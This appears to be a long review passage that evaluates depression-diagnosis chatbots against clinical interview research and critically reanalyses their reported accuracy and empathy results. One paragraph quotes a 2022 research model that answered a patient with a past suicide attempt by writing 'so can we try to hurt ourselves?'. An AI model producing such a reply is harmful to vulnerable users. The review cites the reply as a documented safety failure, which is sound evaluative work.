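Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas (2012), in *The psychiatric interview*, argue that fully structured interviews wrongly treat symptoms as objects that already exist in the patient's mind and only need the right question to reveal them. In their account, a symptom often takes shape only as the patient tries to describe it. For example, patients may use the word "depressed" for sadness, anger, a loss of meaning, several kinds of fatigue, or even voices that say unpleasant things, so a "yes" to a question about depression establishes very little.

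They illustrate this with a 27-year-old man who was interviewed twice. In the structured interview, he reported low mood, lack of energy, poor sleep and thoughts of suicide, which led to a diagnosis of major depression. When asked whether anyone had put thoughts into his head that were not his own, he said no. In the conversational interview, the psychiatrist picked up his earlier remarks about poor concentration and racing thoughts and asked whether they ever became too much. He said the thoughts sometimes took over, and a few questions later he explained that certain solemn thoughts came to him from God. His "suicidal thoughts" also turned out to include ideas of strangling a dog or stabbing his mother to see what would happen. Nordgaard and colleagues think these answers suggest a disorder on the schizophrenia spectrum.

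They also emphasize rapport. Many patients hide experiences they consider shameful or strange, and the interviewer has to convey that nothing they say will be too bizarre to discuss. This is close to the 2023 argument, but they support it with clinical experience and give no figures. Their single case is vivid, but they chose it to support their position, and one case cannot show how often a structured interview goes wrong in this way.

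Two studies of hospital patients found that structured interviews often missed schizophrenia and related disorders. In *Assessing the diagnostic validity of a structured psychiatric interview* (2012), Nordgaard and colleagues had a trained non-clinician interview 100 newly admitted patients with the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID). They compared the results with the joint diagnosis of two experienced clinicians, who drew on several sources, including filmed conversational interviews. Agreement beyond chance was low (kappa 0.18), and the SCID interviews detected only 19% of the patients with schizophrenia. In *Does method matter?* (2023), Kvig and Nilssen repeated the study in Norway with 55 patients and a specially trained social worker as the interviewer. Kappa was 0.21, and the SCID missed 24 of the 44 patients with a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder.

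In both studies, the experts had an advantage beyond skill. The Norwegian experts had medical records, test results, accounts from relatives and several conversations with each patient, while the social worker had about an hour and a half. Kvig and Nilssen acknowledge that SCID diagnoses improve when the interviewer can also use the records. Patients hiding their symptoms probably contributed too. Kvig and Nilssen cite a study of newly admitted patients with psychosis in which about 14% denied all their psychotic symptoms during the SCID interview and a third revealed only some.

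### Where free conversation fails

Clinicians who rely on free conversation also miss a lot, and the evidence for this is at least as strong as the evidence that fixed scripts do. So a chatbot may not do better just by talking to people as a good clinician does.

*Psychiatric diagnosis in clinical practice* (Zimmerman and Mattia, 1999) compared 500 patients seen at one outpatient practice when it used the usual unstructured interview with 500 seen later, when it used the SCID. The two groups had similar backgrounds and similar scores on symptom questionnaires, so the second group was probably no more ill. Yet interviewers diagnosed three or more disorders in over a third of the patients who had the SCID and in fewer than 10% of the others. They diagnosed fifteen disorders more often with the SCID, and anxiety disorders were among those the unstructured interview missed most. Missing an anxiety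 disorder matters in a patient with depression, because patients who have both usually do worse. Clinicians using the unstructured interview probably missed disorders because they stopped looking once they had found one that explained the visit.

The study had no reference standard, so it cannot show that the extra diagnoses were correct. Kvig and Nilssen suspect that some such diagnoses are wrong. In their sample, the SCID gave 27 of the 55 patients at least two diagnoses besides the main one, and they think this focus on additional disorders is one cause of the SCID's errors.

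A smaller study, *Inpatient diagnostic assessments* (2001), did use a reference standard. Three clinicians independently diagnosed the same 56 hospital patients, one with an ordinary unstructured interview, one with the SCID, and one with a computer-assisted structured interview. They then agreed on a final diagnosis for each patient, using all the available information. The unstructured interview matched that diagnosis in 54% of cases (kappa 0.43), while the SCID and the computer-assisted interview each matched it in 86% (kappa 0.82 and 0.81). The comparison somewhat favours the structured interviews, because two of the three clinicians who settled the final diagnosis had used them, but a difference of 32 percentage points is hard to attribute to that alone.

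*Meta‐analyses of agreement between diagnoses* (2009) pooled 38 articles covering nearly 16,000 people and found that clinicians' own diagnoses agreed poorly with those from standardised interviews (average kappa 0.27 across all disorders). Low agreement does not show which method was wrong, but Kotwicki and Harvey (2013) found that diagnoses from structured interviews were more stable than clinicians' own, which is one reason to suspect the clinicians' diagnoses.

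This is a serious problem for the 2023 argument. Practising clinicians have conversational skills that today's chatbots only imitate, and they can offer emotional support whenever they think it will help, but they still miss disorders when they have no list of things to check. A chatbot that was excellent at both would probably miss them too without a list.

### Combining structure with skill

Someone can accept this evidence and still defend conversational interviewing. Nordgaard and colleagues, who favor a conversational style, also dismiss the completely free interview as unreliable. They say the interviewer must be an experienced psychiatrist and must gather enough information to score every item on a set list. The psychiatrist can vary the order and wording of the questions to follow the patient's story. A bare "yes" or "no" never counts, and the patient has to give an example in their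 own words.

Separating structure from skill also helps explain the SCID results. In the 2001 study, a clinician conducted the SCID, and it matched the final diagnosis with a kappa of 0.82. In the two hospital studies whose interviewers had no clinical background in diagnosis, kappa was about 0.2. The patients and the reference standards also differed, so skill may account for only part of the gap. Still, *‘Is it in your basic personality?’* points out that even with a fixed set of questions, interviewers influence the outcome by how they respond to each answer and what they ask next.

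The three objectives from 2023 match this account better than the slogan that a chatbot must be more than a questionnaire, because comprehensiveness requires structure and the other two require skill. A developer could give a chatbot a list of topics that it must cover before it suggests any diagnosis, and leave the order and wording open. Software can easily keep track of such a list, as the computer-assisted interview did in 2001, but it has much more difficulty recognizing that a hesitant "no" needs another question. If the woman in the earlier example wants to talk about her divorce, the chatbot can let her, but it still has to come back and ask about suicide and past mania.

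## How do chatbots combine symptom questions with emotional support?

A chatbot that has to cover a list of symptoms and also respond to feelings must choose after every message whether to move on to the next symptom, ask more about the last one, or offer support. Developers have tried several ways of making this choice since 2022. Sleep is a useful symptom for comparing them because almost every interview covers it, and an answer like "I sleep badly" doesn't show whether the trouble is new or happens nearly every day, as the DSM requires.

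Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is exhausted and can't cope with work any more. A rule-based chatbot would keep to its script and later ask whether she had trouble sleeping. The newer systems use her remark in different ways. They all ran on language models that newer models now outperform, so their designs will stay relevant longer than their scores.

### Learning from example conversations

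Researchers first tried imitation, which meant collecting good interviews and training a model to write the doctor's next message. Real psychiatric interviews are confidential, so Yao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *D4*, collected acted ones in Chinese. The team, which included some of the researchers behind the 2023 argument, worked in three steps:

1. A rule-based chatbot put fixed questions about mood, sleep, appetite, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms to 478 people. By the team's estimate, 214 of them had at least mild depression, and 68 said that a clinic had diagnosed it.
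2. Crowdworkers acted out interviews from these profiles, some as patients and some as doctors. Most of the acting patients did not have depression. The acting doctors had 41 items to ask about in their own words, and the team told them to offer support when necessary. They also labelled the topic of their messages.
3. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists threw out interviews that fell short of clinical standards and wrote a summary of the symptoms for each of the others.

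After these checks and some automatic ones, the team kept 1,339 of 4,428 interviews. Emotional support, which the dataset calls empathy, made up 23.1% of the topics.

For sleep, the acting doctors first asked whether the patient had any problem. If so, they asked in turn about trouble falling asleep, light sleep, waking early, short sleep and frequent dreams. The acting patients had definitions of these symptoms. For example, trouble falling asleep meant needing more than half an hour to fall asleep.

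The trained models first predict the topic of the doctor's next message and then write a message on that topic. Sleep, appetite and bodily complaints share one category, so the prediction does not specify which detail of sleep to ask about. In one published test conversation, the chatbot asked "How about your sleep?" and, after a reply that it was normal, moved on to appetite.

The models were bad at predicting when to offer support. Yao and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the right moments and raises few false alarms. One of their models scored 0.69 for the category that includes sleep, 0.63 for core symptoms such as low mood, and 0.24 for empathy. The empathy score is somewhat harsh because it counts a supportive reply as an error wherever the acting doctor asked a question instead, even if either would have been sensible.

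Still, some failures were real. In one example, a patient mentioned a past suicide attempt and said they were avoiding their parents, and two of the models replied by asking how the patient had been feeling lately. When the researchers gave them the correct topic, empathy, one model advised the patient to get professional help soon, but the other wrote, in the published translation, "so can we try to hurt ourselves?" These models were small by today's standards, but the example shows that a chatbot can offer support at the right moment and still give an unsafe reply.

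Yao and colleagues asked evaluators to talk to one of the trained models and to a rule-based chatbot, in random order. The trained model won on engagement by 20 to 11, on fluency by 19 to 14, on comfort by 18 to 13 and on resemblance to a doctor by 17 to 14. They conclude that it outperformed the rule-based chatbot on all four measures, but they mark these results as p below 0.5, and researchers usually require p below 0.05. By a simple sign test, two equally good chatbots would produce a gap at least as wide as 20 to 11 about 15% of the time, so the comparison is no evidence that users preferred either one. The evaluators were also playing patients from supplied profiles, so they had nothing to hide and no distress to relieve.

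The comparison covered only the quality of the conversation. The team also trained separate models to judge the severity of depression, and the best of them reached an F1 of 0.52 for sorting the acted interviews into four levels. Human actors conducted those interviews, so the result does not measure how well the chatbot interviews. Yao and colleagues also warn that the acted patients' language is not good enough for classifying depression, and they recommend using the dataset to build chatbots instead.

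### Keeping a record of the patient

Training a model to imitate dialogues doesn't give it an explicit record of what it has already learned about the patient. Two systems from 2024 added such a record, and both were trained on relabelled versions of D4.

Lan, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Empathetic Depression-Diagnosis-Oriented Chats*, replaced D4's broad topics with 45 finer labels, 38 for symptoms and seven for the conversation itself, such as reflecting the patient's feelings or affirming what the patient has done. The six labels for sleep cover whether there is a problem, trouble falling asleep, light sleep, waking early, short sleep, and dreams. A separate model updates a record of the patient's symptoms during the conversation. One message can carry several labels, so the chatbot can offer support and ask about a symptom at once. It might tell the exhausted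 woman that she has kept going for a long time under a lot of pressure, and then ask whether she wakes earlier than she used to.

The finer labels brought the chatbot somewhat closer to the acting doctors:

| Share of messages that | Acting doctors | Model with D4's broad topics | Model with 45 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered support | 32% | 6% | 12% |
| Went deeper into a symptom | 25% | 19% | 22% |
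| Repeated an earlier question | 2% | 7% | 3% |

Twenty volunteers rated the empathy of sample replies from 1 to 3, where 2 meant a normal conversation without any empathy. The new model averaged 2.16 and the older one 2.09, both only slightly above that level. The acting doctors averaged 2.32.

Lan and colleagues also report that a model sorting patients into four levels of severity was more accurate when it read the record (average F1 of 0.52) than when it read the conversation (0.46). However, it found only 21% of mild depression cases from the record, compared with 46% from the conversation. As in the D4 study, actors conducted the interviews, so the chatbot's supportive replies could not have affected the result. The record was also unreliable, since the tracking model had every entry right at only 29% of the points where the researchers checked it.

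The other system, from *Enhancing Depression-Diagnosis-Oriented Chat with Psychological State Tracking* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), writes a short note before each reply. The note records the stage of the conversation, what the patient has revealed, a provisional diagnosis, and the next step. The stages come from the psychologist Albert Ellis's account of distress, in which an event leads to a belief and the belief has consequences. The conversation therefore tends to begin with what happened, move on to what the person thinks about it, and reach sleep and appetite towards the end. The chatbot would probably ask the exhausted woman about her job and how she sees herself at work before asking about her sleep.

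ChatGPT played patients from D4 profiles, and annotators compared pairs of conversations. They found the new system more comforting than a model trained on D4 alone in 69% of comparisons and less comforting in 15%. They found ChatGPT, in the doctor's role, more comforting than the new system in 55% of comparisons and less comforting in 33%, but they judged the new system more like a doctor in 54% and less like one in 34%. Support had been the hardest skill for the trained models in 2022. Two years later, a general-purpose chatbot wrote long comforting messages without special training, and asking questions as a doctor would was the harder task.

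Gu and colleagues also measured how well their model judged severity, again using the acted interviews. With four severity levels, it reached an F1 of 0.53, against 0.52 for the best earlier model. It did better when it read a summary of the symptoms (0.76 against 0.72), but neither figure measures the accuracy of an interview the chatbot conducted.

### Symptom questions inside a supportive conversation

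A developer can also start with a supportive conversation and have the chatbot add symptom questions. For *DiagESC*, Seo and Lee (2024) took written conversations in which one person supports another through a personal problem. They cut each conversation at a point where the supporter was about to restate the problem, reflect a feeling, talk about their own experience or offer reassurance. They then had GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, write a question about a PHQ-9 symptom in place of the supportive reply. To avoid asking too early, they used only conversations that had already revealed at least two facts about the person being supported.

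Each question has to ask how often the symptom occurred in the past two weeks, and it should fit what the person has said. The chatbot might tell the exhausted woman that work seems to have worn her down, then ask how often she has had trouble sleeping in that time. If she says almost every night, she scores 3. After all nine items, the program adds up the points and bases its advice on the total, such as seeing a doctor or counsellor.

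This preserves the PHQ-9's scoring and makes the form sound more natural, but it also keeps the form's gaps. The procedure includes no questions about past mania, a recent death or when the trouble began. The chatbot also asks its first symptom question at a point where the original supporter chose to comfort the person, though the instructions for later questions tell the model to consider the person's last answer and support their emotions.

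Seo and Lee produced 976 conversations this way and asked three psychologists to read a sample and score each symptom. The psychologists' scores agreed well with the dataset's, with an average kappa of 0.70, and 0.64 for sleep, weighted to give partial credit for near misses. But no real patients took part, and GPT-4 wrote the patients' answers to match scores that the researchers chose in advance. The agreement therefore shows that the invented answers conveyed those scores clearly. Real people may answer more vaguely.

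Sleep is an easy subject to slip into a conversation, and suicide is much harder. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stigma! Unobtrusively Probe Symptoms in Depression Disorder Diagnosis Dialogue*, designed a system for people who feel ashamed of depression and avoid direct questions. One part of it keeps a checklist of ICD-11 criteria, fills it in from the conversation and picks the next criterion. The other part uses GPT-4 to choose among nine conversational strategies and write the message. Three of these offer support, two manage changes of subject, and four are ways of asking:

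- A loaded question builds in an assumption.
- The "nominative technique" mentions other people's experience first. For sleep, the chatbot might say that some people lie awake when work gets too much, and ask how it is for her.
- A forgiving question is open and free of judgment, such as an invitation to describe what her nights have been like.
- A clarification picks up her own words and asks what she meant by "exhausted".

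The chatbot could also link a question about sleep to her exhaustion, which avoids a sudden change of subject.

Some of this advice fits the research on clinical interviews less well than the rest. The published example of a loaded question, meant to find out about hopelessness, is "Looking ahead, the future is bright, wouldn't you say?" It invites agreement, just as the psychiatrists' questions invited a "no" about suicidal thoughts, so a person without hope has to contradict the chatbot to say so.

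Indirect questions also risk vague answers. In the published example about suicide, ordinary GPT-4 asks directly about self-harm and suicide, and the simulated patient refuses to discuss it. The new system asks whether the patient has ever felt "like things were a bit too much, or even thought about giving up". The patient agrees that it is sometimes so overwhelming that they want to give up. This is a fuller answer, but the patient could mean giving up a job or giving up on life, and a clinician would still have to ask which.

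Cao and colleagues did measure the accuracy of the chatbot's own interviews, with simulated patients made from D4 profiles. They made two versions of each patient, one of which held stigmatising beliefs about depression. The same GPT-4 diagnostic program then sorted the patients into four levels of severity:

| Simulated patients | Ordinary GPT-4 | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Without stigma: correct severity | 40% | 54% |
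| With stigma: correct severity | 25% | 34% |
| With stigma: interview reached a diagnosis | 39% | 60% |

The full system's gain over ordinary GPT-4 with ashamed patients seems to come mainly from completing more interviews. If the accuracy figure counts an interview without a diagnosis as an error, ordinary GPT-4 was right in about 65% of the interviews it completed and the full system in about 57%. Even for patients without stigma, the full system's accuracy was 54%, which is low for a diagnostic tool. The patients were language models instructed to be reluctant, and real people may open up for different reasons.

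### Flexible wording over a fixed diagnostic interview

The systems so far either leave the order of questions to a model or follow the PHQ-9. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAGI*, took their order from the MINI, the structured interview with fixed branches. Four agents, which are language models with separate instructions, divide the work:

- The navigation agent moves through the MINI's tree of questions and keeps the conversation on the current question until it has an answer, even if the person tries to change the subject.
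- The question agent puts that question into words. It can ask directly, explain a term, or add support if the person seems distressed, for example if they repeat the word "overwhelmed".
- The judgment agent compares the answer with the MINI's criterion and sends the question agent back if the answer is unclear.
- The diagnosis agent reads the evidence at the end and lists which criteria it meets.

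In the depression module, sleep comes after duration and appetite. When the exhausted woman reaches it, the question agent can refer to her tiredness. If she answers that she sleeps badly sometimes, the judgment agent classifies this as unclear, and the question agent asks how many nights. If she starts to talk about how overwhelmed she feels, it thanks her for telling it and asks again about the number of nights. After five turns without a usable answer, the chatbot asks her to choose between two fixed answers. Of the designs, this one is closest to the compromise that research on clinical interviews suggests, which combines a compulsory list with free wording. But like a structured interview, it can make an uncertain person sound certain by forcing a choice.

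Bi and colleagues tested conversation and diagnosis separately. In the conversation test, several chatbots interviewed simulated participants, and experts rated the conversations from 1 to 5. MAGI scored 3.46 for guiding the conversation and exploring emotions, and 3.50 for completeness. A single model that followed the MINI's tree scored 3.31 and 3.37, so the gain from MAGI's four agents was small. The experts also rated "accuracy", which meant sound psychology and correct reading of emotions, not correct diagnosis.

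The diagnostic test used 1,002 interview sessions from university mental health services, annotated by two licensed psychologists. The researchers gave the transcripts to four language models and varied only whether the models diagnosed directly or first checked each symptom, its duration and its exclusions against DSM-5. With the checks, agreement with the psychologists (kappa) on depression rose from 0.26–0.34 to 0.54–0.62, depending on the model, and agreement on suicide risk rose to at least 0.84.

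The kappas do not show the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The published rates imply that the psychologists judged 66 of the 1,002 participants to have depression. Without the checklist, GPT-4o identified 41 of them and wrongly flagged 100 other people. With it, the model identified 29 and wrongly flagged 9. The stricter reasoning with the checklist is better for diagnosis, but a clinic screening for depression would have reason to prefer the version without it, which missed 25 people instead of 37.

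Readers can also check a written chain of reasoning for weak steps. In the published example for generalised anxiety disorder, the participant worried "every few days", and the system counted this as meeting the criterion for lasting worry. DSM-5 requires worry on more days than not for six months, which the answer doesn't establish.

### Deciding whether an answer is enough

*AgentMental* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses separate agents, but the main decision is whether to ask a follow-up question. The system works through the eight topics of the PHQ-8, which leaves out suicidal thoughts. After each answer, an evaluation agent rates the need for more information from 0 to 2. If the rating is high enough, a question agent asks for details, up to three questions per topic. Another agent then scores the topic, and at the end an updating agent can revise all the scores based on the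 whole conversation. A shared memory keeps the details of each answer so the chatbot doesn't ask for them again.

In the researchers' example, a patient with severe depression may say only "I do have insomnia", without giving its frequency or duration. The chatbot then asks whether it happens often, or how long it takes to fall asleep. This design would be the most likely to establish how many bad nights the exhausted woman has and how they affect her work. Emotional support plays a smaller part. The agents try to keep follow-up questions easy to answer, but none of them is assigned to offer comfort.

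The test used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of English interviews in which a person behind the scenes controlled the virtual interviewer. A language model played each participant, using the transcript, and AgentMental interviewed it. The researchers compared the result with the participant's own PHQ-8 score, using 10 as the cut-off. Kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method, which read the transcript without asking anything. The published scores imply that AgentMental misclassified three of 35 people and its competitor four, a difference of one person.

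AgentMental's results varied by symptom. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 score for sleep was 64, against 61 for the same competitor, and its score for fatigue was 67 against 57. It did worse on loss of interest (39 against 46) and slightly worse on low mood (56 against 57), the two symptoms that a diagnosis of depression depends on most. The researchers suggest that follow-up questions help most with symptoms that show in the body or in behaviour.

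The simulated participants were based on transcripts that contained little about some symptoms. When Seo and Lee's psychologists tried to recover the questionnaire scores from 20 DAIC-WOZ transcripts, their average kappa was only 0.11, partly because the interviewer had not asked about every symptom. A language model playing one of these people would have had to invent some answers. The reference standard was also a questionnaire, so the test measured how well AgentMental reproduced a PHQ-8 score, not whether the person had depression.

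### What the experiments removed

An ablation, which removes one part of a system and tests what is left, could show whether the supportive part of these designs improves the diagnosis. Four of the teams compared versions of their own system in this way:

| System | What the researchers removed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | One part of the four-part note at a time | Overlap with the acting doctors' wording fell from 45% to 36% without the planned next step, and by less than 2 points without any other part |
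| Cao and colleagues | All nine strategies, leaving only a general instruction to be unobtrusive | Correct severity fell from 54% to 46% for patients without stigma and from 34% to 27% for those with it |
| Bi and colleagues | The step-by-step check against DSM-5 | Kappa for depression fell in all four models, for example from 0.54 to 0.34 in GPT-4o |
| Hu and colleagues | Follow-up questions, the memory, or both | Errors rose from 3 in 35 to 6, 6 and 8 |

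Hu and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest evidence that an interviewing skill helps, since the chatbot made twice as many errors without follow-up questions. But the numbers are very small, and the skill is persistence in asking for facts. Students and a language model rated the system's understanding and sympathy in five cases, but the researchers did not test a version without sympathy.

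Only Cao and colleagues removed supportive replies and measured the accuracy of the resulting interviews. They removed the strategies for asking questions and changing the subject at the same time, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of support. Two details suggest that support was not the main cause of the gain in accuracy. With ashamed patients, the strategies raised the rating for discreet questioning from 3.32 to 3.78 out of 5, but the rating for empathy only from 3.06 to 3.16. The system also chose supportive strategies less often with these patients than with others, and relied more on strategies for asking questions. GPT-4 both ran the chatbot and gave the ratings, so small differences between ratings mean little.

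Bi and colleagues' comparison could not have detected an effect of support, because every model read the same finished transcripts, so the chatbot's sympathy and whatever it drew out of the participants did not vary. To isolate support, researchers would have to remove only the supportive replies, keep the symptom questions and the diagnostic step the same, and compare the diagnoses. The 2023 paper came closer to this than the work on any later system, by removing the request for empathy from a chatbot's written instructions.

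## What happened when empathy was removed from a diagnostic chatbot?

In 2023 Chen and colleagues built a diagnostic chatbot on ChatGPT and had volunteers compare it with a version that lacked the instructions to show empathy. They expected the full version to do best. It was rated higher for empathy than the version without those instructions but lower for engagement, and the differences in accuracy were too small to interpret.

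### How psychiatrists shaped the chatbot

The team wrote instructions, called a prompt, for ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo) instead of training a model. Psychiatrists tried each version of the prompt and pointed out what was wrong with it.

The version 1 prompt contained only an instruction to play a psychiatrist and hold a diagnostic conversation based on DSM-5. With this prompt, ChatGPT asked about nearly every symptom in one message and offered a diagnosis in fewer than five turns.

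Version 2 added requirements to ask one question at a time and to cover eight topics: mood, sleep, appetite and weight, interest in things, energy, work and relationships, thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and medical history. The psychiatrists found that this version seemed indifferent to what the patient said and moved mechanically down the list. They also wanted it to follow up on an answer before turning to the next symptom.

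Version 3 described the psychiatrist as "empathetic and kind". It instructed the chatbot to ask about the duration, causes and specific form of symptoms, and to offer understanding, support and encouragement. The team also had to add examples of detailed questions and empathetic replies. Without them, the chatbot asked superficial questions and expressed empathy mostly by thanking the patient for answering.

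### The experiment

The team tested the prompt with an ablation and compared four chatbots:

- The full-prompt bot used version 3.
- The no-empathy bot used version 3 without the words "empathetic and kind" and without the instruction to offer support.
- The no-list bot used version 3 without the eight topics.
- The trained bot was an older, smaller model that had learned from the acted interviews of the D4 dataset.

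Fourteen volunteers aged 18 to 31, ten of them women, answered online advertisements and completed the study. Each first filled in the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), which classified four of them as having no depression, three as mild, four as moderate and three as severe. Each volunteer then talked to all four chatbots in random order and rated them from 1 to 4. The team calculated the other measures from the transcripts. Accuracy was the share of volunteers whom the chatbot placed in the same severity category as the BDI.

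| | Full prompt | No empathy | No symptom list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy rating | 3.36 | 3.00 | 3.43 |
| Engagement rating | 2.50 | 3.21 | 2.86 |
| Expertise rating | 2.93 | 3.00 | 3.71 |
| Symptom coverage | 58.9% | 66.1% | 38.1% |
| Questions per message | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.22 |
| Average length of a volunteer's reply (probably in Chinese characters) | 8.7 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Four-level accuracy | 36.4% | 18.2% | 55.6% |

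The instructions changed how the chatbots behaved. The full-prompt and no-list bots used several kinds of support, while the no-empathy bot only gave suggestions. But the gap in empathy ratings between the full-prompt and no-empathy bots was five points in total across 14 people. The trained bot showed none of the kinds of support the team counted, but volunteers still rated its empathy 2.71 on average, so the rating is an imprecise measure.

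The no-empathy bot did better than both bots that offered support on engagement, which meant holding the volunteer's attention and making them want to go on talking. It also drew the longest replies, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that people were more willing to talk to it. A simpler explanation is that it broke the rule about asking one question at a time most often, and people who are asked more questions write more. Dividing reply length by the number of questions gives roughly 5.4 for both the full-prompt bot and the no-empathy bot, and roughly 6.7 for the no-list bot, which was the highest.

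The no-empathy bot also had the best symptom coverage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full prompt contained so many instructions about empathy and other matters that the chatbot neglected some symptoms. That is plausible, but the difference is less than one topic per interview. The team measured coverage against 12 topics in 14 interviews, and the published percentages match 99 of a possible 168 topics for the full-prompt bot and 111 for the no-empathy bot. The chatbot was supposed to be comprehensive, but its prompt listed only eight of the 12 topics. A chatbot that followed the list perfectly and asked nothing else would have scored 67%, almost exactly the no-empathy bot's score. The list left out screening for other disorders and three of the nine DSM symptoms of depression, which were problems with concentration, self-worth, and physical symptoms such as slowed reactions.

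The no-list bot's results are the hardest to explain. It covered between four and five topics per interview, but it had the highest accuracy and the highest ratings for expertise. Volunteers had 92% of the symptoms it asked about, compared with 72% for the full-prompt bot, so they rarely had to answer "no". Chen and colleagues think its freer conversation made people feel better understood. However, a chatbot that raises fewer than five topics can hardly establish the five symptoms a DSM diagnosis requires, unless the person mentions some of them unprompted. The ratings for expertise seem to reflect how natural the interview felt, and patients can't easily notice when a chatbot leaves out a question.

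### Stock sympathy

The team read the transcripts to find out why the full-prompt bot had disappointed, and found that it repeatedly said "I understand your feelings" within a single conversation. They thought this made the sympathy seem pre-written, as if the chatbot had not really understood the person's problem.

ChatGPT tends to copy the style of earlier messages in the conversation, including its own, so it is likely to repeat a phrase it has already used. In one published example, the chatbot began successive messages with "Okay, I understand". When the volunteer wrote that their sleep quality was "por", the chatbot apparently did not recognise the misspelling of "poor", since it said it understood and moved on to diet and weight without asking about the sleep problem.

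Later research suggests that this is a general habit of language models. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the content of supportive replies to online posts into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing or giving advice. A single template fitted 83–90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human replies in their first study, and 60–83% of the models' replies and 6% of the human replies in their second. The models restated the problem and validated the feeling, then alternated advice and information with more reassurance. In the first study they asked a question in at most 11% of their replies, which would be a weakness in an interviewer.

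Raters in that study nevertheless found the models' replies more empathic than the human ones, which is the usual result. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that chatbots were favoured in 13 of the 15 studies reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026). But a reader who sees only one reply cannot tell that the next will follow the same pattern.

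*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tactics were repeated from one message to the next across whole conversations. Human supporters reused a tactic in their next message 27% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the 2023 chatbots, and 56% for the later GPT-4. In 69 conversations that users had rated, users tended to be less willing to use the system again when it repeated tactics more. The correlation was weak (−0.29) and was the only significant one of the eight tested, so it may be a chance finding.

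Newer models still had this problem. *MATE* (2025) analysed conversations between 29 young Koreans and GPT-4o and identified a formulaic tone and generic validation as the two main failures. Training can reduce the repetition. Zhan and colleagues rewarded a small model for varying its tactics, which cut repetition by 26%, while its empathy score, which another language model assigned, rose by 25%.

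The 2023 experiment therefore compared repetitive support with almost no support. Good emotional support might have done better, and the full-prompt bot's low engagement rating does not rule that out.

### How much the accuracy figures can show

The full-prompt bot was right twice as often as the no-empathy bot, but the accuracy data are too weak to show that empathy improves diagnosis. Lan, Jin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 study, cite that study in *Depression Diagnosis Dialogue Simulation* (2024) when they write that chatbots built on large language models are more inclined to use emotional support and professional skills to improve diagnosis.

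The accuracy figures of 36.4%, 18.2% and 55.6% don't match any whole number of people out of 14, but they do match 4 of 11, 2 of 11 and 5 of 9. The arithmetic suggests that three interviews by the full-prompt bot, three by the no-empathy bot and five by the no-list bot produced no usable diagnosis. If those interviews counted as errors, the three bots would have been right for 29%, 14% and 36% of the volunteers. A program that put everyone in the "moderate" band would also have been right for 29%.

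On this reading, the apparent benefit of empathy is a difference of two people. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two chatbots were equally accurate. That probability is about 0.64 for the full-prompt and no-empathy bots, and about 0.16 for the no-empathy and no-list bots, which show the widest gap in the table. Both are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

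Fisher's test assumes that the two groups are different people, whereas the same volunteers talked to every chatbot. A paired test would be more suitable, but it requires each volunteer's result with each chatbot, which the published totals do not include. It would also be unlikely to make the difference statistically significant. If both figures come from the same 11 people, the case most favourable to empathy is that the full-prompt bot was right about everyone the no-empathy bot got right, plus two more. This gives a p-value of 0.5.

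The experiment was too small to show whether support affects accuracy, and it would probably have missed even a large effect.

A study of human interviewers is a little more informative, although it concerns training. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), trainees practised with simulated patients, and one group used a system of several language-model agents. In the final examination, that group expressed empathy more often than the control group, by 31 percentage points, but made the right diagnosis in 84% of cases, against the control group's 86%. The examination patients were also simulated, so trainees had no chance to win the trust of someone who was really ashamed.

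### Problems with the measurements

The reference standard was the BDI, a symptom questionnaire. Chen and colleagues had argued that questionnaires cannot give a trustworthy diagnosis because patients hide their condition, yet they used one as the correct answer. If a volunteer played down her symptoms on the form but later told a supportive chatbot about them, the chatbot might judge her depression to be moderate when the form had put it at mild, and the study would count the chatbot as wrong. The openness that the team hoped to encourage could therefore have lowered the score. The BDI measures only the severity of depression, so the accuracy figures do not show whether any of the chatbots could distinguish depression from bipolar disorder or grief.

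The volunteers were probably not very reluctant to talk either. They had answered an advertisement for a study about depression and had just completed a form on the subject. Each then had four interviews about the same symptoms, and by the last they may have been giving short, practised answers. Randomising the order spreads this effect across the chatbots, but 14 people could not cover all 24 possible orders.

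At the end, the website asked volunteers to adjust their scores so that no two chatbots tied on any measure, which would force differences where a volunteer saw none. The published results don't fit this rule. Four different whole numbers from 1 to 4 add up to 10, so the four average ratings on each measure should too, but the averages for empathy add up to 12.5. Either many volunteers gave tied scores, or the scale was not the one described.

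The team also says it removed the words "empathetic and kind" and the instruction to offer support from the no-empathy bot's prompt, but the appendix prints that prompt with both included and the list of topics missing. The prompt printed for the no-list bot has the list but lacks the empathy wording. The two prompts were probably swapped in the table, because the results fit the team's description. The no-empathy bot offered only suggestions and covered most of the listed topics, while the no-list bot offered plenty of support and covered few. If the prompts were swapped, anyone who copied them as labelled would reverse the two conditions.

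### What the psychiatrists did differently

The study's eleven human psychiatrists, two of them still graduate students, expressed empathy less often than the chatbots did, asked more about what each symptom was like and more often checked for other disorders. Their messages were less than a third as long as those of the ChatGPT bots, but their conversations were longer, averaging 32 to 33 turns against 23 to 26.

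The psychiatrists also spread their questions more evenly. Most of the chatbots concentrated on emotion and sleep, whereas the psychiatrists gave relatively more attention to physical symptoms, work and relationships. To check for other disorders, they asked specifically whether the patient had ever felt the opposite, full of energy and plans, whether the patient heard strange voices when alone, and whether the anxiety was only about social situations. Asking such questions would not have improved a chatbot's results, because the reference standard was the BDI.

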